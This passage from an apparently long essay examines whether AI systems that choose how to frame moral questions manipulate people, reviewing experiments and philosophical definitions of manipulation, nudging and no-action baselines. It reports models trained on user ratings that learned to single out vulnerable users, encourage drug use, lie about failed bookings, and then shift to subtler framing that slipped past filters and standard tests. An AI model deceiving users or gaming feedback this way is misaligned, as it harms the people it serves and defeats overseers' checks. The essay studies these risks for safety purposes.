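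Another task comes closer to framing by order. People had to press a key for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one. The system could change only when the rare symbols appeared, not how many there were. By placing more of them late in the task, it raised the average number of mistakes from 9.5 to 11.7. This shows that a machine can find an effective order without a psychological theory of why it works. However, pressing the wrong key is a lapse of attention, not a judgment. Other researchers have since applied the same approach to the explanations that accompany AI recommendations. They modelled how people respond to these explanations, then altered them to steer decisions, often without people noticing anything wrong.

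Language models can learn to steer users even when nobody sets that as the goal. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In a therapy setting, some of these users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage the behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

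Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. In another setting, the model earned good ratings by telling users that a failed booking had gone through. When Williams and colleagues had a second AI remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying. It instead learned to talk users out of booking through selective framing, which is harder to catch than a lie. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also failed to distinguish the original model from the one that targeted 2% of users.

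These results show that training on feedback can produce targeted influence, but not that real users would reward it. Williams and colleagues argue that training can produce such influence even if only a small minority of users reward it. They also cite a user study by Wen and colleagues, who found that RLHF can teach models to convince human evaluators that wrong answers are right. Paid annotators are probably harder to target individually, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer and can learn only which frames work on average.

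### Advice on moral questions

In December 2022, ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against, depending on the wording of the question or on chance. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) showed its answers to people in the US before asking them about one of two trolley cases, pulling the lever or pushing a man off a bridge. Some participants knew the advice came from a chatbot, while others thought it came from a moral advisor.

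The advice influenced verdicts in both cases, and in the bridge case it reversed the majority's verdict. Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot made no significant difference. Eighty percent of participants said they would have given the same verdict without the advice, but the verdicts they thought they would have given still differed according to the advice they had read.

The order of the questions hardly affects people's verdicts on the bridge case, yet advice changed them. Advice can apparently change some moral verdicts that simpler framing can't. It told people what was right and gave reasons, and they may have deferred to it or found the reasons convincing. Both groups knew the same facts about the trolley, so new information about the case doesn't explain the effect. A system that described the case favourably but recommended nothing might have had far less influence.

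The size of the effect is also uncertain. As planned, Krügel and colleagues analysed only people who correctly identified both the advice and its source, 767 of the 1,851 they recruited. Excluding the rest could distort the comparison if, for instance, people who disagreed with the advice were more likely to misremember it. Everyone received advice, so the experiment can't show how far either recommendation moved people from the judgment they would have made without it.

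Later work supports the main finding and adds limits. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people, in which ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's did. Some decisions were resistant to influence, especially those based on negative emotions. People who were more afraid of being wrong were easier to influence, but people who trusted AI more were not.

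An update can also change an AI's moral advice for all its users at once. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, meaning more favorable to sacrificing one person to save several. If users follow such advice, a change like this could alter many people's judgments without anyone intending it.

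### Can a system tell which frame will work on whom?

Choosing a frame for each person requires predicting how that person will respond. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had a chatbot present classic decision problems to 1,648 people. Three of the problems involved framing, and the researchers had scripted the frames. They then asked language models to predict each person's choices from their demographic details and earlier conversation.

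The predictions were poor. Each problem had two options, so a coin toss would be right half the time. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the model that matched people best overall, was right 60% of the time on a version of the disease problem, 48% when the frame was a distance in miles or minutes, and 63% when the frame was a reminder about the environment. Replacing people's replies with random text barely changed its accuracy, so its predictions seem to have depended little on what individuals said.

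Someone who wants to exploit framing needs to predict a person's judgment under both frames. Even if they correctly predict that Ana will approve of the triage policy when she reads that it saves five, they still don't know whether she would reject it when she reads that it abandons one. Pilli and Nallur couldn't test whether both judgments can be predicted, because each participant saw only one frame.

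Even weak predictions of which frame works on each person can raise a system's score. In the hospital example, knowing each person's frame raised the system's average score from 5.5 to 6.4. A system that predicted the right frame only 60% of the time would still get a fifth of that gain. The models in Williams and colleagues' study identified their targets far more reliably, but their task was only to distinguish gullible simulated users from independent ones.

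A system may also be able to make people more susceptible to framing. In Pilli and Nallur's experiment, framing had a small effect on the disease problem after an easy conversation (*h* = 0.20, not significant) and a large one after a demanding conversation that required people to compare and remember several options (*h* = 0.73). The environmental reminder followed the same pattern, but describing distance in miles or minutes did not. A system might therefore influence people more by holding a long and complicated discussion before the question than by making a better guess about the person.

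### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments lets an AI choose between descriptions that state the same facts about a moral case and then measures how real people judge it. Each has some of the necessary features:

| Experiment | Whose judgments changed | Who chose the words or order | Same facts in both conditions | Moral question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | People's | AI | No | No |
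| Akbulut and colleagues | People's | AI | No | Partly, on public policy |
| Dezfouli and colleagues, rare symbols | People's | AI | Yes, in a different order | No |
| Krügel and colleagues | People's | Researchers, from answers an AI wrote | Yes, with advice added | Yes |
| Pilli and Nallur, disease problem | People's | Researchers | Yes, on the usual reading | Disputed |
| Hwang and colleagues | AI models' | AI | Intended, but doubtful in places | Yes |

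The closest evidence comes from Hwang and colleagues, who had one language model reframe moral cases to change another model's decisions. Researchers could run a similar experiment on people, using cases like the hospital's triage policy. They would write perhaps ten descriptions of each case, and independent readers would check that they all stated the same facts. The AI would have to choose from these descriptions, because it may change the facts if it writes its own.

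After a short conversation with each participant, the AI would choose which description of the policy to show them. It would try to win approval in one group and rejection in another. The difference between the two groups' verdicts would show how much the choice of frame can shift them. Everyone in a third group would read the description that had won the most approval in a pilot study. If the AI won more approval than this by choosing for each person, that would show it can exploit individual differences. Some participants should also judge the same description twice, to estimate how many verdicts change even when the description stays the same.

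Such an experiment would need to be fairly large. If 50% of people approved in one group and 60% in another, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 390 people per group. The benefit of choosing a frame for each person may be smaller, and detecting a rise from 50% to 55% would require about 1,560 people per group. Three groups of that size would have fewer than half as many participants as Google DeepMind's evaluation.

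## What makes a choice of frame manipulative if no frame is neutral?

Manipulation usually leads someone into a mistake. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago manipulates Othello into falsely believing that his wife has been unfaithful. Ana's case need not involve such a mistake. Suppose the triage policy saves two more lives than treating all six patients would, which is one of the cases her standards leave open. An AI system that scores better when people approve gives her the description with "saves", and she approves. The description is true, she understands it, and her standards permit her verdict. But they would also have permitted her to reject the policy, and she would have rejected it if the system had said "abandons".

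Either the system did nothing wrong, then, or the wrong lies somewhere other than in the verdict.

Some framing effects are easier to object to than others. Yeo argues in *Framing effects from misleading implicatures* that a doctor can mislead a patient with an accurate survival or death rate if the two rates suggest different limits for the true figure. Mandel makes a similar point about the disease problem. *Consent's Been Framed* argues that framing effects can invalidate a patient's consent, much as ignorance can, and that eliminating the effects solves the problem. These arguments work best when the patient would still believe or choose something if the wording had no effect. In Ana's open cases, she may have no verdict without the effect of the wording.

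### How philosophers define manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most definitions into three groups, according to whether they describe manipulation as bypassing people's reason, tricking them or pressuring them.

In the strict sense, an influence bypasses someone's reason if it works without any deliberation on their part, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Ana reads the description and thinks about it, so the system has not manipulated her by this standard. But hardly anything would then count as manipulation, since even guilt trips and nagging leave a person able to deliberate. A looser definition, which counts any non-rational influence, is too broad. People dress up for job interviews and ask others to imagine being on the receiving end of an action without manipulating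 anyone.

The looser definition is also hard to apply to Ana. If "saves" influences her by reminding her of five lives, it gives her a good reason. If it influences her through its approving tone, the influence is non-rational, but so is that of the disapproving tone of "abandons". Measuring how far each word pushed her would require a neutral frame, meaning a description with no tone at all.

Robert Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery that involves more than false beliefs. In 1996 he proposed that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Attention can fall short too, when a person dwells on something less relevant to the choice. In his 2025 version, the manipulator induces a mistake, which can be a faulty state of mind or a choice against one's better judgment.

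Ana's beliefs about the policy are true, and approving of it is not a mistake. If she is making a mistake, it is more likely to be in how she divides her attention, because "saves" draws it to the five patients. How much attention the sixth patient deserves depends on how much it matters to turn someone away. By her standards it matters to some extent, but those standards don't determine exactly how much. So there is no exact division of attention she ought to reach, but a description that made her forget the sixth patient altogether would induce a mistake.

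She may also think the system chose its words to inform her, when it chose them to win her approval. Or she may think she firmly favours the policy, when another description would have turned her against it. These beliefs are false whichever verdict on the policy is right, so a system that induces them can be manipulative on Noggle's account.

This depends on who decides what counts as a fault. Some philosophers, including Noggle (1996), hold that a manipulator tries to induce a state of mind that the manipulator considers faulty. Others hold that the state must actually be faulty, whatever the manipulator thinks. The second standard suits AI systems better, because an AI system may have no view about what Ana ought to believe or attend to, and under the first standard it then could not manipulate her.

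Definitions of manipulation as pressure fit nagging, sulking and peer pressure, which all make refusing unpleasant. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a patient who takes a drug because the doctor would be upset by a refusal. The word "saves" doesn't make rejecting the policy unpleasant in this way. "Abandons" comes closer, because it may make Ana feel guilty about approving, but whether the guilt is excessive again depends on how much it matters to turn someone away. In Noggle's 2025 account, pressure gets people to choose against their better judgment, but in the open cases Ana has no settled judgment to go against.

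### Hidden influence and indifference

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) argues that using information about people to influence their decisions threatens their autonomy. It defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. We can apply this definition without a correct verdict or a neutral frame, because it depends on what Ana notices. She sees the word "saves", but she probably doesn't realise that it decides her answer.

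A nurse who said "saves" without thinking would influence Ana just as covertly but wouldn't be manipulating her, because Susser and colleagues also require that the influence be intentional and exploit a vulnerability in how the person makes decisions. "Vulnerability" has to mean something that others can exploit. If it meant a tendency to get things wrong, the definition would depend on there being a correct verdict after all.

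On this account, disclosure can keep a choice of frame from being manipulative. Ana would learn the system's purpose from a general notice that it words things to win approval, but not how the wording had affected her. If the system also told her that she might have rejected the policy had it written "abandons", the influence would be about as visible as it can be. If she still approved, the system would not have manipulated her. This account may be too lenient, because people can know about an influence and still give in to it. Many people would call nagging and peer pressure manipulative, even though they are usually obvious to their targets.

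Michael Klenk drops the requirement that manipulation be hidden, arguing in *(Online) Manipulation* that it is sometimes overt but always careless. The word "careless" was misleading because it suggested laziness, and manipulators often plan with great care. *Rethinking Manipulation* restates the test as whether the influencer chose the means of influence in order to reveal reasons to the person. Someone who shares a news story to show which group they belong to fails this test, even if the story happens to contain good reasons.

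Ana's system fails it too. "Saves" reveals a reason in favour of the policy, but the system chose the word because it wins approval. We can see this without knowing which verdict is correct or having a neutral description to compare. Admitting the motive doesn't help, because it confirms that the system didn't choose the word to reveal reasons. It would help if the system also gave Ana the other description, in order to show her what she might be overlooking.

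Klenk's test also suits systems that may have no intentions. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* focuses on influence that is not accidental, whether or not anyone intended it. If training rewarded a system for approval and it came to say "saves" for that reason, its choice of words is not accidental. But the test is very broad. Someone who dresses up for a date isn't trying to reveal reasons either, so indifference to reasons may be better as a ground for suspicion than as a complete definition of manipulation.

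The table applies these accounts to one of Ana's open cases. In the last column, the system tells her why it chose "saves" and that she might have answered differently if it had said "abandons".

| Manipulation as | Needs a correct verdict? | Needs a neutral frame? | Without disclosure | With disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, strictly | No | No | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |
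| Any non-rational influence | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear, though Ana may discount the tone |
| Trickery | Only to find a mistake about the policy | No | Manipulative if she misjudges the system's purpose or her own certainty | Not manipulative if she believes what it tells her |
| Pressure | No | No | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |
| Hidden influence | No | No | Manipulative | Not manipulative |
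| Indifference to reasons | No | No | Manipulative | Manipulative, unless the system is trying to show her both sides |

### Definitions written for AI

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four axes along which notions of manipulation differ: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It does not settle on one definition.

A system has an *incentive* to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. One way to check is to diagram what affects what and look for a path from the system's actions through the person to its reward. Ana's case has such a path, because the system's words affect her verdict and her verdict affects its score. Disclosure doesn't remove the path unless it stops the words from affecting her. But an incentive isn't the same as manipulation, since a system may never learn to act on it, and an untrained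 system could in principle behave manipulatively by chance.

Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends an effect if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. *Intent* in this sense doesn't require a conscious mind. They suggest adapting a test by Kenton and colleagues, who ask whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. For Ana, the question would be whether the system would say "abandons" if that word won approval instead. It would switch if it selects words for approval, but not if it says "saves" because the sentence is clearer.

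This test doesn't require a correct verdict or a neutral frame, but a developer would have to apply it carefully, because a finished model might keep saying "saves" out of habit even though it learned to do so because the word won approval in training. To test such a model, the developer would have to reverse the effects during training and see whether the model learned the opposite habit.

*Covertness* raises the same issues as hidden influence and is hard to measure. Asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes. Researchers could instead measure how well people understand the system, but even its designers may not understand how it works.

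*Harm* is the axis that fits Ana's case least well. On one definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. Approving does not leave Ana worse off by her own standards. Working out what would have happened otherwise also means comparing her with a version of herself who never met the AI, which has its own problems.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion. It counts an AI's output as manipulative if the output meets three conditions: it is likely to shape what people do, believe or prefer; it does so by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts) or by misrepresenting information; and it is likely to damage the autonomy, quality or integrity of people's decisions.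 Rational persuasion works by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

They adopt a definition of bias as "systematic and predictable errors in judgement" that come from relying on heuristics. If Ana's approval is not an error, the system has not exploited a bias in this sense. It may still have exploited a shortcut, since she answered from the first description she read. Whether this made her decision worse depends on the comparison, and a decision made under "abandons" would be no better. The stronger charge is that the system damaged her autonomy, because its goal determined which of her own concerns she had in mind when she answered.

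Akbulut and colleagues changed the definition so that a manipulator *deliberately* circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, and rational persuasion requires transparent goals. Ana's system hides its goal, so it isn't rationally persuading her. But it may not be manipulating her either, if she can still reason well about what she has read. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the contrast between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body.

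The two papers agree that the process of manipulation does some harm, even when it has no bad result. Something like this must be true if the system has wronged Ana. But this harm is supposed to be damage to her reasoning, and it is hard to see how the system caused such damage by giving her one true description and leaving out another.

### If some frame is unavoidable, can choosing one be wrong?

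An argument used to defend nudges might also clear the system of manipulation. A nudge steers people by changing how options are presented, without forbidding any of them, as when a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea, point out that the food has to go somewhere and that every arrangement affects what people take. Since some influence is inevitable, they argue, one should choose the arrangement that leaves people best off. Sunstein (2024) adds that people can't eliminate this influence, however committed they are to freedom. Similarly, the system can't describe the triage policy to Ana without choosing a frame.

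Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch reply that an environment can influence people without anyone exercising power over them, but that someone who arranges it to produce a particular choice does exercise such power. In a passage quoted in Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, they compare nudges with seat belt laws. A driver who resents the law still chooses to obey it, though from limited options. Shaping people's choices can instead reduce their control over their own evaluations, which Hausman and Welch find "alarmingly intrusive" even when it is for people's benefit.

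The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with a story about a crowded subway train. Jones can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but he uses this as cover to bump a rival for a job out of the door, so that the rival is late for the interview. Jones acts wrongly even though bumping into people was inevitable, so influence can be unavoidable and still be used wrongly. The story doesn't show that Ana's system acted wrongly, though, because the rival suffers a clear harm and Ana does not.

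Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, defend a narrower version of the argument. Their example is Carolyn, a cafeteria manager who can predict how every possible layout, including the one she inherited, will affect what customers choose. Whichever layout she uses, she is choosing an effect she foresees. Customers can't fairly complain that she took control of their choices, because she couldn't avoid doing so. They could complain about Naïve Bill, who knows only one way to influence choices and could have refrained from using it.

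Ivanković and Moles also imagine James, an expert who takes over a cafeteria where the staff have reproduced Carolyn's layout by accident, unaware of its effects. James knows what the layout does and leaves it in place. If James and Carolyn are morally equivalent, it makes no moral difference whether the expert created the arrangement or knowingly kept it.

On this view, a system that can predict Ana's responses well is in Carolyn's position. Its knowledge makes it more effective but also weakens the complaint that it chose a frame knowing what the frame would do. Carolyn predicts only how her customers will behave on the whole. A system might learn to predict individuals, but if anything that would make Carolyn's defence stronger when applied to the system.

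The defence is weaker for AI in another way. Ivanković and Moles consider choosing an arrangement at random to avoid control, but doubt this would work for a doctor explaining a diagnosis. A system that writes text can easily pick between two descriptions at random, so its control over Ana's verdict isn't inevitable. Randomising would still leave her verdict to chance, though, rather than give her control over it.

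Ivanković and Moles allow that people can object to the direction in which an arrangement steers them, even where control is inevitable. But Ana has little to object to in her open cases, because her standards permit either direction. Sunstein (2024) faces the same difficulty with his test, which is whether a nudge makes people better off as judged by themselves. When the nudge constructs the preferences that people use to judge the result, the test leaves several options open. If direction is all that matters, the system is free in these cases to steer Ana towards whichever verdict earns it the higher score.

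That conclusion is harder to accept when many people answer many questions. Suppose a hospital puts ten policies to a public vote, and people divide on each one as they did on the triage policy, with 20% following the frame and the rest split evenly. One system always uses the clearest description, which happens to favour approval on five policies and rejection on the other five, so five pass. Another system always uses the description that favours approval, and all ten pass with 60% of the vote.

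On five of the policies, the two systems use the same words and get the same result. The frame-dependent voters don't decide the matter for themselves under either system, but the approval-seeking system has made the vote reflect its own goal. The complaint against it is about power and doesn't depend on any voter having made a mistake. Schmidt's *The Power to Nudge* (2017) sets out a similar objection to government nudging, that a far-reaching power to nudge gives governments uncontrolled power, or "alien control", over citizens.

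The example is also relevant to whether intent matters. Ivanković and Moles suspect that when an effect is nearly certain, foreseeing it is morally close to intending it. They may be right about a single policy. But over ten policies, a system that merely foresees the effects of its wording will often act against its own interest, which a system that chooses its wording for those effects will never do.

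### Is there a principled line between counsel and manipulation?

Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that anyone can draw a line between manipulation and legitimate influence. Byrnes works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general abilities like a person's, and would like to give it a motive not to manipulate people. The motive would need a definition so precise that even a very capable system couldn't find loopholes in it. Like Armstrong, Byrnes thinks that people's goals are underdetermined and easy to change. He adds that there seems to be no principled difference between changing them in a good way, by counsel, and in a bad way, by manipulation.

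Byrnes thinks the ordinary idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and they press it, we trace the action back to Bob's will instead of theirs. This treats a person's will as a starting point with no causes behind it. But everyone's desires have causes, and the better a system can predict a person, the less sense it makes to ask whether an action began with them.

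People also tend to call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't, and those who are good at influencing others usually describe their own conduct in the kinder way. Byrnes gives the example that there are books called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, but not *How to Manipulate People*. An AGI with a motive not to manipulate might similarly class everything it said as advice while gradually shifting people's values towards its own goals.

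Byrnes reviews several possible definitions of manipulation and finds problems with all of them. Under the one closest to the accounts that suit Ana's case, the AI should give people relevant information without aiming for them to want anything in particular. Byrnes thinks this fits our intuitions well but would make an AGI useless for its most important job, explaining new and difficult truths. A good teacher has to care whether the student ends up understanding, and what people believe is closely connected to what they want.

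One commenter suggests that the AI could aim for people to understand the evidence fully, but not for them to reach a particular conclusion. This works well for Ana, because the facts are few and a system can check that she knows them and has considered why each might matter, while gaining nothing from either verdict. It works less well for the long explanations Byrnes has in mind, because someone has to decide what counts as understanding, and a system that treated agreement as a sign of understanding would be aiming for a particular conclusion.

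John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, argues in a comment that a precise notion of non-manipulation probably does exist. General intelligence seems to work by dividing problems into subproblems and handing each to a part of the mind. A part could often do better on its own subproblem by taking over other parts. A mind whose parts kept doing this could not solve complicated problems, so any working general intelligence must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating one another. Wentworth guesses that different minds would arrive at much the same solution, but concedes that his argument doesn't show what it is.

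Byrnes replies that human minds aren't divided into parts in this way. Someone who needs to dry a wool sweater before going out doesn't ruin it in a hot dryer, because they still remember that they want to look nice. Wentworth answers that people often do get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Byrnes thinks the only lesson for AI is the familiar one that a system should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind and not act against them.

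Even if Wentworth is right, his solution might not help Ana in cases where she has no settled view. Within a mind, each part has a definite task, and manipulation means replacing that task with another. Ana has no definite view of the policy for the system to replace. A rule based on Wentworth's idea could protect her settled views, such as her refusal to turn someone away for the sake of one extra life, but it would need an addition to cover how a system may behave when she has none.

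### Objecting to the reason for the choice

We can object to some influences without a principled definition of manipulation. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, thinks that manipulation shades into other kinds of influence. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it is enough to find what makes people suspicious of an influence and ask whether that feature is a problem.

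In Ana's case, the system's reason for choosing the frame is suspicious. It used "saves" because of the verdict the word would produce, and it kept this from her. This counts as manipulation under the accounts based on hidden influence and indifference to reasons, neither of which requires a correct verdict or a neutral frame. It also counts under the trickery account if Ana came away with a false belief about the system's purpose or about how settled her own view was. Under all three accounts, a system is not manipulative merely for having a frame, or for choosing a description because it makes the considerations on both sides easier to see.

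If a system openly admits to choosing words for their effect, the hidden-influence criterion no longer applies, but the indifference criterion does. Indifference seems the better guide here, because the system's goal still determines what Ana thinks about after the admission, and the admission protects only people who notice it and can act on it. In the discussion under Byrnes's post, one commenter imagines an AI that wants a future full of pink ponies and openly says it will keep emphasising how good that future would be, so the user can tell it to stop. Another commenter replies that the AI might also steer people away from the questions that would lead them to stop it.

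How serious the wrong is depends on how Ana's verdict is used. If she is only passing the time, the system has nudged her towards one of two opinions she could happily hold, which is at most a minor wrong. If the hospital treats her approval as permission, or counts it with thousands of others, the system has helped decide who gets treatment while appearing only to ask her opinion.

The objection is to the system's reason for choosing a frame, so reading its messages may not reveal the manipulation. Two systems could send Ana the same true sentence, one to help her see what is at stake and the other to win her approval, and only the second would be manipulating her. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest prompting language models to classify text as manipulative, which might catch a guilt trip but could not tell these two messages apart. To distinguish them, a developer would have to examine what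 training rewarded and test whether the system changes its words when their effect on people changes.

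## Can manipulation be measured against what the person would have judged without the AI?

Suppose Ana would have rejected the triage policy if the AI system had never spoken to her, but she approves of it after reading the system's description. The system has changed her verdict, whatever her standards allow. Several proposals for limiting manipulation start by comparing what a person comes to want with the AI to the *no-action baseline*, which is what she would have wanted or judged if the AI had done nothing. This comparison doesn't require a correct verdict or a neutral frame, so it might work even where Ana has no settled view.

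### Influence as a departure from the baseline

Carroll and colleagues make the comparison precise. In their model, a person passes through a series of states of mind, each of which scores outcomes in its own way. Write θ₀ for her state of mind at the start, θ₁ for her state of mind one step later, and so on. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability of each possible series when the AI does nothing at every step. An AI's policy *influences* her if it changes any of those probabilities. With P₀ for probabilities when the AI does nothing and P_π for probabilities under the policy π, the policy influences her if

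P_π(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, …) ≠ P₀(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, …).

The definition covers good influence as well as bad, so a tutor who gets a pupil interested in chemistry counts as influencing the pupil. It uses probabilities because a person could develop in many ways without the AI. For example, Ana might have heard about the policy from a nurse who admires it or from a newspaper that doesn't.

A definition based on probabilities can also miss influence. Suppose someone asks Ana about the policy every day, and without the AI she would approve on a random half of the days. The AI gains from her approval on busy days and from her rejection on quiet ones, and each day is equally likely to be either. If the AI gets the verdict it wants every day, she still approves on a random half of the days. Under the definition, there is no influence, although the AI has determined every answer. To detect it, one would have to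 compare her approval rates with and without the AI separately for busy and quiet days.

A developer can estimate the baseline for a large group by withholding the AI from a randomly chosen part of it. The baseline for Ana alone is always a guess, because she either talks to the AI or doesn't.

### Four objectives that try to keep the standard fixed

An AI also needs an objective. Carroll and colleagues compare eight, four of which are meant to stop the AI from gaining by changing the person. In the table, R_θ(t) is the score that someone in state of mind θ gives to what happens at step t. The AI maximises the expected total over all steps.

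| Objective | Whose scores count | Total to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person's as she was at the start | Σₜ R_θ₀(t) |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those of every self she might have become without the AI, weighted by probability | Σₜ Σ_θ P₀(θₜ = θ) × R_θ(t) |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her own at each step, with influence forbidden | Σₜ R_θₜ(t), allowing only policies for which P_π = P₀ |
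| Privileged reward | Those of one state of mind, θ*, that the developer picks | Σₜ R_θ*(t) |

Initial reward permanently ties the AI to the person's starting views, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in, even though it looks safe because changing her doesn't change the scores. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at the start, showing him conspiracies for three steps scores 300 and leaving him alone scores −300. If he recovered by himself, the best policy would be to convert him again. They also describe a cooking game in which a player initially cares only about delivering plates, but would come to like handling onions after trying it. A robot serving the player's initial preferences would block the way to the onions, even when an onion would help the score.

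Optimizing for initial reward can also lead an AI to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. Judged by that ambition, the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he then rates every step at −10. In another example, someone wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than their target. The AI does best by frightening this person about dehydration until the target rises to three. The person then drinks the two units they originally wanted, but is anxious and dissatisfied.

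Natural-shifts reward avoids some of the lock-in. Without the AI, Bob the conspiracy theorist would recover after one step, so from then on the reward is based on his natural preferences, the ones he would have had without the AI. Over three steps, the best policy is to show him one conspiracy and then leave him alone, for a total of 100 + 10 + 10 = 120. But this objective doesn't help Derek. He would have kept wanting to be a poet without the AI, so his natural preferences are the same as his initial ones, and the AI still pushes him into poetry. The objective also doesn't reward the AI for helping people develop better standards than they would have reached by themselves.

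Constrained real-time reward does protect Derek, because it forbids the AI from changing him at all, but it also leaves the AI able to do very little. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only optimal policy under this objective is to do nothing. The same constraint would prevent a therapist or teacher from doing their job.

Privileged reward works if the developer picks the right state of mind (θ*) to judge from. No general formula can make that choice, because cases that call for different answers can be mathematically identical. Most people would trust Bob's judgment before his conversion, for example, but might trust Diana's after her trainer has got her exercising. Even a sensible θ* doesn't rule out influence, since privileging Derek's ambition would again make him an unhappy poet.

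In Ana's case, the standard set by initial reward depends on when the AI arrives. If she has already read a leaflet that says the policy "abandons one", the standard is her resulting rejection of the policy. If she has read nothing, her initial state contains only her general concerns, which in the open cases don't decide between the verdicts. Natural-shifts reward would weight the verdicts by how likely she was to encounter each description, so a newspaper's circulation could determine the result. The constraint would forbid the AI from changing those probabilities. A developer using privileged reward might choose the judgment Ana would make after reading both descriptions. That seems reasonable, but in the open cases the standard is still the developer's choice.

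### Learning what the person would have said

Armstrong and colleagues base what an AI should learn on what would have happened without it. To stop the agent in their envelope example from writing its own goal, they suggest telling it to maximise the reward that someone would have written in the envelope an hour later if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write a note, but that note gives it no evidence of what the envelope would have contained if the agent had stayed off.

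Their general method works for any default policy, of which staying switched off is only one. The AI works out what it would have observed under the default and what goal it would have learned from that. It then pursues that goal, whatever it actually does:

P(goal | world) = Σ P(history | default policy, world) × P(goal | history),

where the sum runs over all the histories of actions and observations that might have occurred. The AI's real behaviour appears nowhere on the right-hand side, so the learning process is uninfluenceable.

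Armstrong and colleagues tested the method on a small grid, using their example of the child who asks a parent which career to follow. The agent could walk to some money, worth 10 to a banker, or to a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and every move cost 0.1. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so the counterfactual agent's goal was whatever she would say. The standard agent adopted the answer of the first parent it asked. The scores below take the mother's answer as correct:

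| What the parents would say | Counterfactual agent | Standard agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Both "doctor" | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.0 | 2.45 |
| Always the same as each other, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother was certain to say "banker", the standard agent wasted moves walking over to hear her answer. The −0.1 is the result for the agent mentioned earlier that took the money without asking. These are failures no matter whose answer counts, because going straight to the money is better for both a banker and a doctor, and in the other case the parents agree.

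The gap between the counterfactual agent's 5.0 and the standard agent's 2.45 depends on treating the mother's answer as correct, which follows entirely from the default policy that Armstrong and colleagues chose. The standard agent asked the father because he was closer, and lost points only when he disagreed with the mother. If his answer had been the correct one, the standard agent would have averaged 5.2 and the counterfactual agent 2.25.

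In the hospital example, where 20% of people approve only if they read that the policy "saves five", a leaflet could play the mother's role. If the default is that the hospital hands out its existing leaflet and the AI says nothing, the leaflet's wording determines whether those people count as approving or rejecting. The AI then gains nothing by choosing its own words, as with any fixed rule for counting them. But it has to estimate what each person would have said under the default, and nobody can check that estimate by asking someone who has already heard the AI's description.

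### Penalising every change in a person's values

Max Harms, another AI safety researcher, wants AI systems that people can correct and that therefore don't manipulate them. Harms doesn't know how to define the difference between manipulation and good counsel, and suggests penalising both as a stopgap. The AI's score would combine how much power it gives people with how closely their values match the ones they would have had if the AI had done nothing. Harms admits that this would discourage an AI even from discussing the history of philosophy.

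In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes objected that the plan is worse than Harms acknowledges, because plain true information can change what a person wants. Harms replied in a comment that the penalty should cover only changes to terminal values, meaning what someone wants for its own sake. The AI could tell Harms that a shop was closed, even though this would change Harms's mind about going there, but it should not change how much Harms cares about pigs by telling intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes then conceded that the objection might be overstated, but still had no idea how to give an AI a motive that depends on a distinction this abstract.

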